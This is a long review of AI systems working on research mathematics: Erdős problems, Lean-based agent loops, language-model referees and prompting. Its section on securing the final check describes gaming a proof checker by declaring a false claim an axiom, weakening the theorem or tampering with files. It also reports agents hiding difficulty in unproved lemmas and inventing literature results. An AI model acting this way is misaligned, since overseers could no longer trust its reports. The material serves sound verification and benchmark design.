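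The solution to Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others, falls between a found proof and a new one. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two AI enthusiasts, obtained it from GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. Tao wrote that the result was not in the literature as far as anyone knew, but that people had found similar results with similar proofs. Barreto has also stressed that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

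OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 is much nearer to the other end. In 1946, Erdős conjectured how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found a counterexample with existing tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that, according to Quanta Magazine, no one had successfully applied to the problem. The new step was seeing that those tools could be used here.

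### How investigators judge where a result came from

The simplest check is whether a solution first appeared after the model's training data ends, since the model can't have memorised it if so. But this only works if the solution hadn't appeared earlier, and related material can be older. Scientific American reports that even one of First Proof's unpublished problems had a partial proof online, which its contributor, Martin Hairer, had overlooked on his own website and an internet archive had preserved.

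AI-generated solutions also make it harder to tell a found proof from a new one. Yao and colleagues collected 110 recently solved problems, and for 55 of them the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics. They argue that a model has in effect seen a solution if an earlier model from the same line produced it, whatever the training cutoff, so for each model they test, they exclude the problems its predecessors solved. Stump and colleagues have a related worry about the Leipzig questions, which were made public in June 2026 without answers. They expect scores to rise for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability as papers on the underlying research appear, and say this may already have affected the September results.

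Investigators also search for earlier solutions, and this can take longer than checking the proof. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. They ended up with 13 correct answers to the questions Erdős had meant to ask:

| What the agent did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Located a solution in the literature | 5 |
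| Found a solution that people later located in the literature | 3 |
| Solved part of a problem, apparently for the first time | 3 |
| Solved the whole problem, apparently for the first time | 2 |

At one point there were nine apparently new results, but the literature search reduced the number to five. Some of the earlier solutions were in unlikely places. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

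One earlier paper is enough to refute a claim that a proof is new, but a failed search cannot confirm the claim. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced that an AI model had solved problem 333, which he believed no human had done. Within hours, another user of Bloom's website pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled it. Mathematicians now also post AI models' failed searches on the site. Bubeck and colleagues describe such a search as a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. Feng and colleagues call their count an upper bound on novelty, and find it plausible that people had already discovered all the remaining solutions but had not thought them worth publishing.

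The record of a run can show whether the model copied a solution from a page it had opened. Feng and colleagues read their agent's reasoning for the three rediscovered solutions and found no sign of copying. But they could not rule out that the agent had absorbed the ideas in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

Comparing the proofs as well is more informative. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on gradient descent, a standard method for minimising a function in small steps. That version proved that the method has a desirable property for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the function can bend. A second version, already online, had raised the limit to 1.75/L, the best possible value. GPT-5 Pro proved the property up to 1.5/L. Bubeck checked that the model had not searched the web, and found that its proof was quite different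 from the one in the second version and closer to the first. The weaker result and different proof are good evidence that the model did not copy the second version, though it had the first to build on.

An expert in the field must ultimately judge how new an idea is. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that an argument is valid, but it cannot show where the argument came from. Bloom has read five proofs and disproofs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Erdős problems and that Lean accepted. The proof for problem 548 is surprisingly short. Bloom considers the proof for problem 571 the most difficult of the five. That problem concerns how many connections a network can have before it must contain a given pattern, and Bloom expects it will take some time to work out how the proof relates to the substantial earlier research on it.

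## Agent loops and proof checkers

Computer algebra and the literature give a model material for an argument, and a proof checker such as Lean lets it find and repair mistakes before it submits anything. Researchers have built systems that use a checker this way, ranging from one model with a compiler to teams of agents that work on a problem for days. Feedback from the checker greatly improves results in formal mathematics, but there is much weaker evidence that teams of agents do better than a simple loop between one model and the checker.

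### From a single reply to a loop

*AutoformBench*, a benchmark released in November 2026 by researchers at Meta and several universities, shows how little a model can do without feedback. Each of its 341 tasks gives the model a theorem from an advanced course or textbook, stated in Lean, and the source's proof in ordinary language. The model must write the proof in Lean, including any definitions and lemmas missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. On the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, the researchers also asked two models for a complete proof in one reply. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash on 3. When they worked in a loop with Lean, they succeeded on 163 and 148, respectively.

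Formal proofs are long, which explains part of the difference. GPT-6 Astra's accepted solutions added a median of 319 lines of code, and one mistake can make the whole proof fail. In a loop like the one with SageMath, the model can use Lean's error messages to fix its mistakes one at a time.

A small example shows what an error message adds. Suppose a model needs the fact that if you subtract b from a and then add b back, you get a. It finds a suitable theorem in Lean's library and writes:

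```lean
theorem restore (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a := by
  refine Nat.sub_add_cancel ?_
```

The first line states the claim for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The second applies the library theorem, and the question mark stands for a part that the model has not yet filled in. Lean responds:

```
error: unsolved goals
a b : ℕ
⊢ b ≤ a
```

The last line is what the model still has to prove. The library theorem applies only if b is at most a, and nothing in the claim guarantees that. In fact the claim is false. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0, and adding 5 back gives 5 instead of 3. The model can repair its lemma by adding the missing assumption:

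```lean
theorem restore (a b : ℕ) (h : b ≤ a) : a - b + b = a := by
  exact Nat.sub_add_cancel h
```

Lean accepts this version, and the model must then prove that b ≤ a wherever it uses the lemma. It could easily have overlooked this condition in a prose proof.

A model can also leave a gap in a Lean file on purpose by writing "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean compiles the rest of the file as if the proof were there, which lets the model test the outline of a long argument before it has proved the parts.

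### Which tools the loop needs

The agents in *AutoformBench* could edit files, run short pieces of Lean in a scratchpad, compile the whole submission with a build command, and search Mathlib with a tool called Loogle. The researchers tested which of these tools mattered by removing them individually and in combination on a fixed set of 72 tasks. The budget stayed at $200 per task.

| Tools available | Solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol |
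|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 36–38 | 43–44 |
| No scratchpad | 36 | 45 |
| No Loogle | 35 | 44 |
| No build command | 24 | 39 |
| No scratchpad and no build command | 1 | 4 |
| File editing only | 1 | 1 |

Both models failed almost completely when they had no way to run Lean. Losing only one tool usually mattered little because the models found substitutes. Without the build command, GPT-5.6 Sol used the scratchpad to recreate it on 26 of the 72 tasks. Without Loogle, it searched the library's files directly, and its typical number of file reads per run rose from about 7 to 55. Losing the build command affected Gemini more, eliminating about a third of its successes. Without the scratchpad, Gemini solved nearly as many tasks, but they typically cost 1.8 times as much.

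The file-editing row also helps separate the effect of feedback from that of computing, which the first comparison could not do because a single reply uses far less computing than a loop. With file editing only, the models could have spent $200 on thinking and rewriting, but they still solved one task each. A model without feedback may stop before spending that much, but the result strongly suggests that most of the gain comes from running Lean.

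These tasks come with a proof in ordinary language, so they mainly test whether a model can turn known mathematics into valid Lean. The experiment does not show that Lean helps a model find new ideas.

The rule for ending a run also matters, because some models stop too early. If a model reported failure before it had spent 10% of its budget, the scaffold normally prompted it to keep working. Without this rule, Gemini would have solved 138 of the 341 tasks instead of 179, and GPT-6 Astra 269 instead of 281. The rule didn't help Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 did slightly better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, where it solved 218 tasks instead of 211, including 20 it had failed in the benchmark's simpler loop. On 18 of those 20, it took the same mathematical approach both times but stopped too soon in the simpler loop.

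### Making the final check secure

A model that only needs Lean's approval can try to get it without proving the theorem. In the example above, adding an assumption was a legitimate repair because the model had written the lemma itself. If it did the same to the theorem it had to prove, it would be solving an easier problem. It could also declare the false claim to be an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof:

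```lean
axiom shortcut (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a

theorem restore (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a := shortcut a b
```

Lean compiles this without an error. A benchmark therefore needs a final check that the model cannot influence.

Adamczewski describes such a check for OEIS Open, his benchmark of conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Each attempt uses three containers (isolated computing environments) without network access. The model works in the first, and only the text of its proof leaves that container, so tampering with the local copy of Lean or the problem file has no effect on the check. A clean copy of Lean compiles the proof in the second container. Compilation has its own container because a Lean file can run arbitrary programs while it compiles.

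In the third container, a program called SafeVerify compares the result with Adamczewski's own copy of the problem. The theorem and every definition it depends on must be identical, because a model could otherwise keep the theorem's wording but change its meaning. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, and a leftover "sorry" fails because it counts as an extra one. Finally, SafeVerify runs every step through a fresh copy of the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks the logic, in case the model has inserted a result that the kernel never checked.

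*AutoformBench* uses a similar program called Comparator, then checks accepted proofs again with a second, independent kernel. The models' final reports on whether they had succeeded agreed with the check in all but ten of 2,969 cases. In those ten, the model reported a success that the check rejected.

Even good checkers can disagree on some proofs. When Adamczewski ran Comparator on the submissions of Claude Opus 4.8, it rejected the proofs of five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources, so the model's score fell from 147 to 144.

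A proof checker verifies the proof, but it cannot verify that the Lean statement means what the mathematician intended. This distinction is central to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal mathematics with language models. In OEIS Open, for example, one conjecture is that a sequence matches, after a shift, another sequence shown in a figure in a paper. The Lean version defines the second sequence as a copy of the first, which makes the conjecture trivially true, and a model proved it for $3.

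### AlphaProof Nexus: many agents and a shared pool of sketches

The loops described so far involve one model working alone. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which many agents build on one another's unfinished proofs. The agents share proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but may still contain "sorry" in place of some proofs. The first sketch contains only the theorem and a "sorry". Markers show which parts the agents may edit.

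The paper illustrates the process with Erdős problem 125, which concerns sums of two numbers, one written with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and the other with only 0s and 1s in base 4. The question, open since 1996, is whether these sums have positive lower density, which roughly means that their share of all whole numbers never falls towards zero.

A prover agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives a sketch and some earlier attempts. It edits the sketch, compiles it and reads the errors, as in a simple loop. In the example, the prover chose "no" as the answer and divided the proof into lemmas, each with "sorry" in place of its proof. It then sent these subgoals to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system trained by reinforcement learning to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean. AlphaProof can return a proof, which goes straight into the sketch, or a disproof, which shows that the subgoal is false,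 or it can fail to find either.

AlphaProof proved every lemma but one. The prover concluded that this lemma was too large and divided it further. One part was to find powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, and another was to study the gaps between the sums at that size. AlphaProof then proved all the parts.

Most sketches remain incomplete, but they still enter a shared population, where other agents rank them. Lean can only check whether a proof is finished, not how close an unfinished one is to success. Rating agents, based on the cheaper Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore compare sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system converts the results into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. New provers mostly start from highly rated sketches, though the selection rule also gives less explored ones a chance. The search ends when a sketch contains no "sorry" and passes the final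 check.

DeepMind ran the system on 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems, and it resolved 9, or 2.5%. Two of the nine are parts of a problem from 1970. Computing cost a few hundred dollars for each solved problem, not counting the other 344. The system also proved 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures, or 9%. Tsoukalas and colleagues used Gemini to write the Lean versions of these conjectures, and a human reviewed the 44 successes.

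The failures show why the whole proof needs a final check. The best-rated sketches for unsolved problems often hid the entire difficulty in one "sorry", in a lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. The agents did this even when told not to. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the agent had made up but described as known results from the literature. A rating agent that judges plausibility may well reward both kinds of sketch.

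### A minimal loop on the same conjectures

Adamczewski gave the same 492 conjectures to ordinary language models in a very simple loop. Each model worked alone with a text editor, a tool that reported its remaining budget, and a command line that could run Lean, Python and SageMath. The loop did not use a shared population, ratings or AlphaProof.

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the conjectures, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Each attempt could cost up to $50, but Opus 4.8's successful attempts averaged $10. The Nexus team told Adamczewski that their own successes on these conjectures had also averaged roughly $10.

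The two counts are not quite comparable. Nexus had to prove that the Lean definition gave the right first few terms of each sequence before it attempted the conjecture, and its 44 successes passed a human review. Adamczewski used the Lean statements as they were and did not review them, so some of the 147 may be faulty statements that were easy to prove. But faulty statements would have to be very common to account for a threefold difference.

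The comparison also changes both the scaffold and the model. Nexus uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out about two months before GPT-5.5 and about three months before Claude Opus 4.8. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro in the minimal loop would have been the most direct way to separate the two effects, but Adamczewski did not do this.

He did test a more elaborate scaffold with the model held fixed. On the same 100 conjectures as in his literature test, with a cap of $200 each, three models could also delegate work to subagents, keep a persistent memory and maintain a to-do list. These additions did not improve their results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored between 36% and 41% in every version of the scaffold, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 28% or 29%. But the additions are quite different from an evolving population of sketches, so the test provides little evidence about whether the Nexus design helps.

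Tsoukalas and colleagues provided better evidence on that when they tried three simpler versions of their system, all based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the nine Erdős problems the full system had solved. In the simplest version, the provers worked independently with Lean and left notes in their own sketches for their next session. It solved all nine problems. The full system was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, which were among the hardest, but cost about twice as much on most of the others.

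So the shared population and AlphaProof can be worth their cost on hard problems and a waste on easier ones. That fits the OEIS results, since a large search is hardly needed when a model can prove a little-studied conjecture for $10. However, the ablation is small, and the advantage on hard problems rests on two examples. The ablation also favours the full system because it includes only problems that system had already solved, which excludes any that the basic agent could solve but the full system could not.

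The model mattered much more. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic agent with the smaller Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it solved none of the nine, and neither did AlphaProof on its own. Newer models are therefore the most likely explanation for most of the gap between 44 and 147. The simple design helped mainly by not limiting them. Tsoukalas and colleagues say they chose the complex system because simple loops had performed poorly on competition problems when they planned the project, and that models have improved much since then.

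### Loops that check proofs in ordinary language

Lean works best in fields that Mathlib covers well. Tsoukalas and colleagues succeeded mostly in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation. In much of algebraic geometry, by contrast, a model might have to formalise a large body of theory before it could state the problem. Some researchers therefore build loops in which another language model, rather than Lean, checks the proofs.

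Rethlas, which Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, has two agents. The author agent writes a proof as a series of lemmas, and the referee agent reports errors and gaps back to it. The loop ends when the referee finds nothing wrong. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, explains that the author keeps its memory between rounds so that it does not repeat failed ideas, while each round has a new referee that is given only the written proof. A referee that had followed the reasoning behind the proof might be more likely to accept it.

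Rethlas follows one line of attack at a time and rereads its whole draft in every round. Its successor, Danus, divides the work among three to nine agents. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Danus* that each worker tries to prove one small claim, which enters a shared "fact graph" only if a referee accepts the proof. Workers can then use that fact without rereading its proof. The graph also records which facts depend on which others, so if a fact turns out to be wrong, the system removes it and everything that depends on it. A main agent assigns the tasks but cannot add facts, so its guesses about strategy cannot enter the proof as established results.

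Even when every fact in the graph is correct, turning the graph into prose adds new steps between the facts, and these can contain errors. Danus therefore sends the whole finished manuscript back to the referee.

Pharos, the latest system in this line, is for stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra. *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle* (2026), whose main result Pharos proved, describes the system's central "route board", which records the state of every approach. According to Liu, a worker in Pharos spends one or two hours on each fact, compared with about ten minutes in Danus.

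Liu, who helped to develop several of these systems, compares them with the underlying models on research problems:

| Problem | Model in its ordinary interface | Model in the agent system |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof | Rethlas with GPT-5.5 found a correct proof in 44 minutes |
| A conjecture about polynomials of matroids | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did not finish | Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol found a counterexample in 5 hours |
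| Tangent classes of matroids | GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress | Danus, with GPT-5.5 as its workers, found a solution in about 5 days |
| A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture | GPT-6 Astra Pro failed, even with expert guidance | Pharos with GPT-6 Astra found a proof in 20 hours |

(Matroids are structures that generalise the idea of independent vectors.)

The agent systems clearly produced results that a few prompts in a chat window did not, but it is much harder to say how much of this comes from their design. They usually ran for hours or days, and nobody gave the model alone the same amount of computing. Danus also used more than one model, with Claude Opus 4.8 as its main agent and 13 consultations with GPT-5.5 Pro on the matroid problem.

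The choice of problems favours the systems too. Liu tried Danus on tangent classes after a colleague, Ronnie Cheng, mentioned that GPT-5.5 Pro could not prove the main results of his new paper. If researchers pick a problem because the model alone has failed on it, the agent system can only look better or equal. It is fairer to compare Danus with Rethlas on the same problem, since both used GPT-5.5 and a referee. The referee accepted no proof from three runs of Rethlas, while the one run of Danus succeeded. But Danus used far more computing. It established 3,157 facts, and the final proof needed only 499 of them.

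Liu also reports that Danus can hold back stronger models, and Pharos leaves out several of Danus's features, including the outside consultant. As with AlphaProof Nexus, components that help one generation of models can hinder the next.

### How reliable is the referee?

A loop that uses a language model as referee is limited by the referee's judgement. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes subtle logical gaps as a critical weakness of agents that work only in ordinary language, particularly when they assess their own long proofs. Liu and colleagues report that their referee accepted almost no wrong proofs on the problems they tested, but Liu later listed occasionally accepting wrong proofs among the limitations of Danus.

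Even the successful proof about algebraic groups contained a faulty citation. Rethlas requires its author agent to quote in full every theorem it cites, but the theorem the agent needed was in a copyrighted book. The agent cited a theorem from a survey instead, and that theorem does not include the statement the proof relies on. Lean would have rejected this step because it does not accept a citation in place of a proof.

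OSVerify, a system from Stanford University, is meant to make the referee stricter. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that confirming a suspected error is easier than finding one. One agent divides the proof into smaller and smaller pieces and proposes possible errors in each. Another examines each suspected error repeatedly and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if the second agent confirms at least one such error.

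The aim is to save experts' time without losing correct proofs, which are rare on hard problems. Let p be the share of proofs that are valid, T the share of invalid proofs that the system rejects, and F the share of valid proofs that it wrongly rejects. For every valid proof that gets through, an expert has to read on average

1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − F))

proofs. Nie and colleagues therefore fix a limit for F and compare how high T can go. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected when it could wrongly reject at most 5% of the valid ones. All the methods used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers chose because it is weak compared with the problems.

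| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole proof | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, with extra training for the second agent | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means the method could meet the 5% limit only by accepting every proof. If one proof in ten is valid, the improvement on First Proof from 35.9% to 58.0% means an expert reads about five proofs for each valid one instead of seven. OSVerify also beat voting on First Proof at every token budget tested, so its advantage there is not due only to using more compute.

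The percentages are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the test proofs to set the rejection thresholds for both OSVerify and voting. The First Proof set also contains only 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows just one wrong rejection. Even the best version accepted more than a third of the invalid research-level proofs.

With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other reviewers missed. It reported a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived the corrections. Liu describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of AI review, by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had found nothing wrong with the draft, but OSVerify found an error while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra.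 These cases are good evidence that a more systematic search finds more errors. They don't show how many errors OSVerify misses, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in those papers.

A loop that works in ordinary language can also have its proof checked in Lean. Ju and colleagues gave Rethlas a question in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. Once Rethlas had a proof, a second system called Archon translated it into Lean and filled several nontrivial gaps in the argument and in the papers it cited. The finished version passed Comparator. Rethlas could look for a proof without having to write Lean, and checking the final version did not depend on a language model's judgment.

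## Prompts, hints and human guidance

Every set-up described so far includes a prompt, which can state the task and its rules, suggest a way of working, encourage the model to keep going, or supply mathematical insight, such as a useful lemma. Only the insight adds mathematics. A model that solves a problem after being told to try harder has done the mathematics itself, but if it needed someone to supply the key lemma, that person deserves part of the credit. Controlled experiments have found large effects from relevant insight and from the stated rules. There is much less controlled evidence about encouragement, even though several famous prompts of 2026 contain it.

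### More than forty prompts for one kind of question

*Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) describes a five-week search for the best prompt for one task from a competition on equational theories. The model is given two equations and must decide whether every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. A magma is a set with an operation, ⋆, that turns any two elements into an element of the same set.

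For example, x ⋆ y = y ⋆ x does not imply (x ⋆ y) ⋆ z = x ⋆ (y ⋆ z). If ⋆ is the distance between two numbers chosen from 0, 1 and 2, their order makes no difference, but (1 ⋆ 1) ⋆ 2 is 2 while 1 ⋆ (1 ⋆ 2) is 0. However, x = y ⋆ y implies every other equation. It makes every element equal to y ⋆ y, so the magma has only one element, and any equation holds there.

Competitors wrote a "cheat sheet" that the model received with each question. Cázares tested more than 40 versions, mostly on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, without tools. On 400 hard questions, about half of them true implications, the model scored 59.75% with no sheet. It judged 82.6% of the true implications correctly, but only 38.0% of the false ones. The best sheet raised the score to 79.25%. Its instructions were to check first for equations that allow only one element, and then to try a list of small magmas as counterexamples.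 That list is mathematical content, so the gain doesn't come purely from better instructions.

Longer sheets were not better. The longest scored 54% on a sample of 50 questions, and another long one made Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answer "false" every time. When Cázares merged a sheet that was good at true implications with one that was good at false ones, the merged sheet scored close to their average. Cázares concludes there is a "single-prompt ceiling" at roughly 71–79% for this model.

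The evidence for a ceiling is weak, since Cázares ran only two of the sheets on all 400 questions, and another competitor reached 81.3% on the official version of the same test. The gains also did not carry over to other questions. In the competition's own evaluation, the 79.25% sheet scored 55.5%, slightly below the 56.3% that the model scored with no sheet. A simpler sheet that had scored 71.8% in Cázares's tests got 65.3%. On a different set of hard questions, the model did worse with either sheet than with none. The precision of these percentages is unclear, because Cázares gives the official sample as 20 questions, which does not fit percentages like these. Other competitors had the same trouble, with one sheet scoring 99.0% on one hard set and 56.3% on the other.

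A tester who tries dozens of prompts on the same problems and reports the best score will probably overstate how much the prompt helps. The tester can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of problems and reporting its score on another.

### How the problem is stated

The wording of a problem can also affect how well a model solves it. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) compares original and reformulated versions of 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming. Eight models attempted them with the same solving instructions, so any difference in their results comes from how the problem was stated. In one example, a model missed a gap in a logical argument but found it once the premises were written in symbols.

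Models differ in how sensitive they are to a problem's wording. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) presents a logic problem either as bare constraints or inside a description of biological research. With the bare constraints, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best answer in 43 of 48 cases and Claude Opus 5 in 46. The scientific framing affected the Claude models more than the GPT models, and the pattern held for four additional versions. Comparing two models on a single wording may therefore partly measure which model the wording suits.

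The rules about permitted answers can have an even larger effect. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses pairs of engineering problems, one sound and the other made impossible by a contradiction. In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the model to check for flaws and let it answer "flawed" instead of "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5 then rejected all nine flawed problems, up from three. But the warning also made five models reject sound problems. GPT-5.5 handled seven of the nine pairs correctly without the warning but only four with it.

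The researchers then tested a prompt that added the "flawed" option but no warning. On a larger set, this raised the number of pairs Opus 5 handled correctly from 12 to 30. Evidently, the model could already find the contradictions, and the main obstacle was that the answer form had no suitable place to report them.

Some prompts for open problems do the opposite, instructing the model to assume that a proof exists. This would probably make the model give up less often but produce more false proofs. A fair test would have to count both, as the engineering study did.

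### Asking for more effort

Models sometimes decline to attempt hard mathematics. In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected about 14,000 research-level problems, most of them unsolved, and had two open models attempt them to produce training data. They filtered out responses that made no real attempt at the problem and those that contained invented citations.

However, few of the remaining attempts were good. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol each judged a sample of the training data and rated only about 4% of the attempts correct. This is unsurprising for open problems and fairly small models, but it shows that an attempt can fall far short of a solution. *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* (Goedecke, 2026) describes a similar result with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 255 moves with eight disks. A small Qwen model, modified to remove its tendency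 to refuse, attempted the puzzle but failed about halfway through.

Asking a model to continue can help when it has stopped too early, as some models did in *AutoformBench*. The wording of the request matters too. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) studies repeated follow-up requests. In mathematics, the models quickly settled on one line of reasoning and changed little from turn to turn, yet several reached correct answers late in the conversation. Requests to explore other approaches worked much less well, often leaving accuracy below 20%. The models included small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, so current models may respond differently. Each additional turn also gives the model more compute, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the wording.

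Persistence can also keep a model on the wrong approach. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes an attempt to solve research problems from First Proof with AI agents. On one problem, an agent repeatedly told to try harder spent eight hours on the same approach. A human then asked what kind of problem it was and had the agent list the levels at which the problem could be attacked. The agent found an elementary combinatorial proof within fifteen minutes.

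The question contained no lemma and suggested only a way of working, but the person who asked it had used mathematical judgement to recognise that the agent was stuck in the wrong approach. The new proof also built on partial results from the failed phase. With only one such case and no rerun, nobody can say whether the agent would have changed its approach by itself in the ninth hour.

### Giving the model the steps

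Mathematical hints are easier to test because researchers can control exactly how much each hint reveals. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, had GPT-5.4 divide problems into intermediate goals, or milestones. They then gave other models the problem alone, the problem with a roadmap of the milestones, or the problem with the roadmap and the correct answer to every milestone. They always withheld the final step, which combines the results.

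The experiment also included controls to check whether the hint's content mattered. Some models received a roadmap for a different problem, general advice to break the problem into parts, or the right roadmap with wrong milestone answers. The table shows how many problems a model solved with each kind of help.

| Help given | Main set (354 problems) | MATH500 (35) | AIME competition (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
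| None | 96 | 3 | 2 |
| Roadmap for another problem | 78 | 2 | 5 |
| General advice to use steps | 96 | 2 | 5 |
| Correct roadmap | 123 | 15 | 17 |
| Correct roadmap, wrong milestone answers | 119 | 13 | 14 |
| Correct roadmap and milestone answers | 140 | 15 | 15 |

(The models had eight attempts at each problem. One correct attempt was enough in the main set and AIME, while MATH500 required three.)

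General advice to work in steps did not improve results on the main set, while the correct roadmap raised the number of problems solved by 27. The gain came from the mathematics in the hint rather than from a longer or better organised prompt. The roadmap helped even when the milestone answers were wrong, so much of the difficulty for these models lay in working out which steps to take.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether six models could solve each milestone separately. On 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every milestone but never the full problem, even when given the roadmap and all the milestone answers. They call this the composition gap. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts but failed the full problem all eight times when given both answers. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b solved the full problem in six of eight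 attempts with the same information.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues chose the problems. They kept those where an early version of Qwen3-8B could solve the milestones but not the whole problem, so the percentages do not describe mathematics problems in general. Grading errors also inflated the figure, and removing the suspected errors lowers the range to 24–37%. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026, and a stronger model might combine the steps easily. But the experiment shows that solving the parts is poor evidence that a model can solve the whole problem, so a user who has checked that a model can prove each lemma still has to check that it can combine them.

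### The prompts behind the discoveries of 2026

The best-documented discovery prompt is OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. The conjecture says that if no single connection holds two parts of a network together, the network has a collection of loops that together use each connection exactly twice. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved it with this prompt, which is about two pages long and does all four things described above.

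Much of the prompt states the task, defines its terms and lists results that do not count, such as proofs for special kinds of network or reductions to another unproved conjecture. Another large part suggests how to work. The model may run up to 64 agents at once and should pursue a "genuinely diverse portfolio of approaches". The main agent must keep a register of these approaches, avoid telling most agents which one is currently favoured, and mark a route as blocked when it depends on a lemma as hard as the conjecture itself. Other agents must try to find errors in every candidate proof.

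The prompt also instructs the model to spend "at least 8 hours" on the problem before considering giving up, and not to return a partial result. The instruction to "assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists" may also encourage persistence, since it removes a reason to stop.

That assumption also adds some mathematical information, because it directs the model to look for a proof and not a counterexample. If the conjecture had been false, all 64 agents would have been looking for a proof that did not exist. The prompt also lists broad types of method and errors to look for, such as counting a route that repeats a connection as a loop. An expert could write this list without knowing how to prove the conjecture. The prompt does not contain the key idea of the proof, so the central argument seems to be the model's own.

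Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that "all it took" was telling the AI not to give up. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told the magazine that most of the prompt is there to make the model put in enough effort. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* says the run took just under an hour, so the model evidently stopped because it had a proof, well before the eight-hour minimum. The instruction not to give up may still have kept it from giving up sooner, but the prompt also provided 64 agents, a search strategy and a system for checking proofs, any of which could have made the difference.

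Anthropic's team used much shorter messages when it asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Claude soon turned to a related question and made a major advance on it after 650 failed ideas. The humans mostly encouraged the model, for example by telling it to "believe in itself" and "keep going". Claude still left the problem it had been given, but the encouragement may have kept it working on the easier one.

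Goedecke argues that models generally need this kind of support. His evidence is that Claude Mythos kept trying to give up while looking for a cryptographic attack, and users had to tell it to continue. He thinks models have learned to solve long-standing problems before learning that they can. This is plausible, and Son and colleagues also found that models sometimes make no real attempt at a hard problem. However, Goedecke does not compare runs with and without encouragement.

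A transcript shows which messages came before a success, but not which were necessary. Users who write encouraging messages tend to let the model work longer, and each "keep going" starts another round of computation, so a plain "continue" might have worked as well. Readers also rarely see the conversations in which the same words failed. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's observation that "successes are announced and failures are not", and note that human insight may have steered such searches to an unknown degree.

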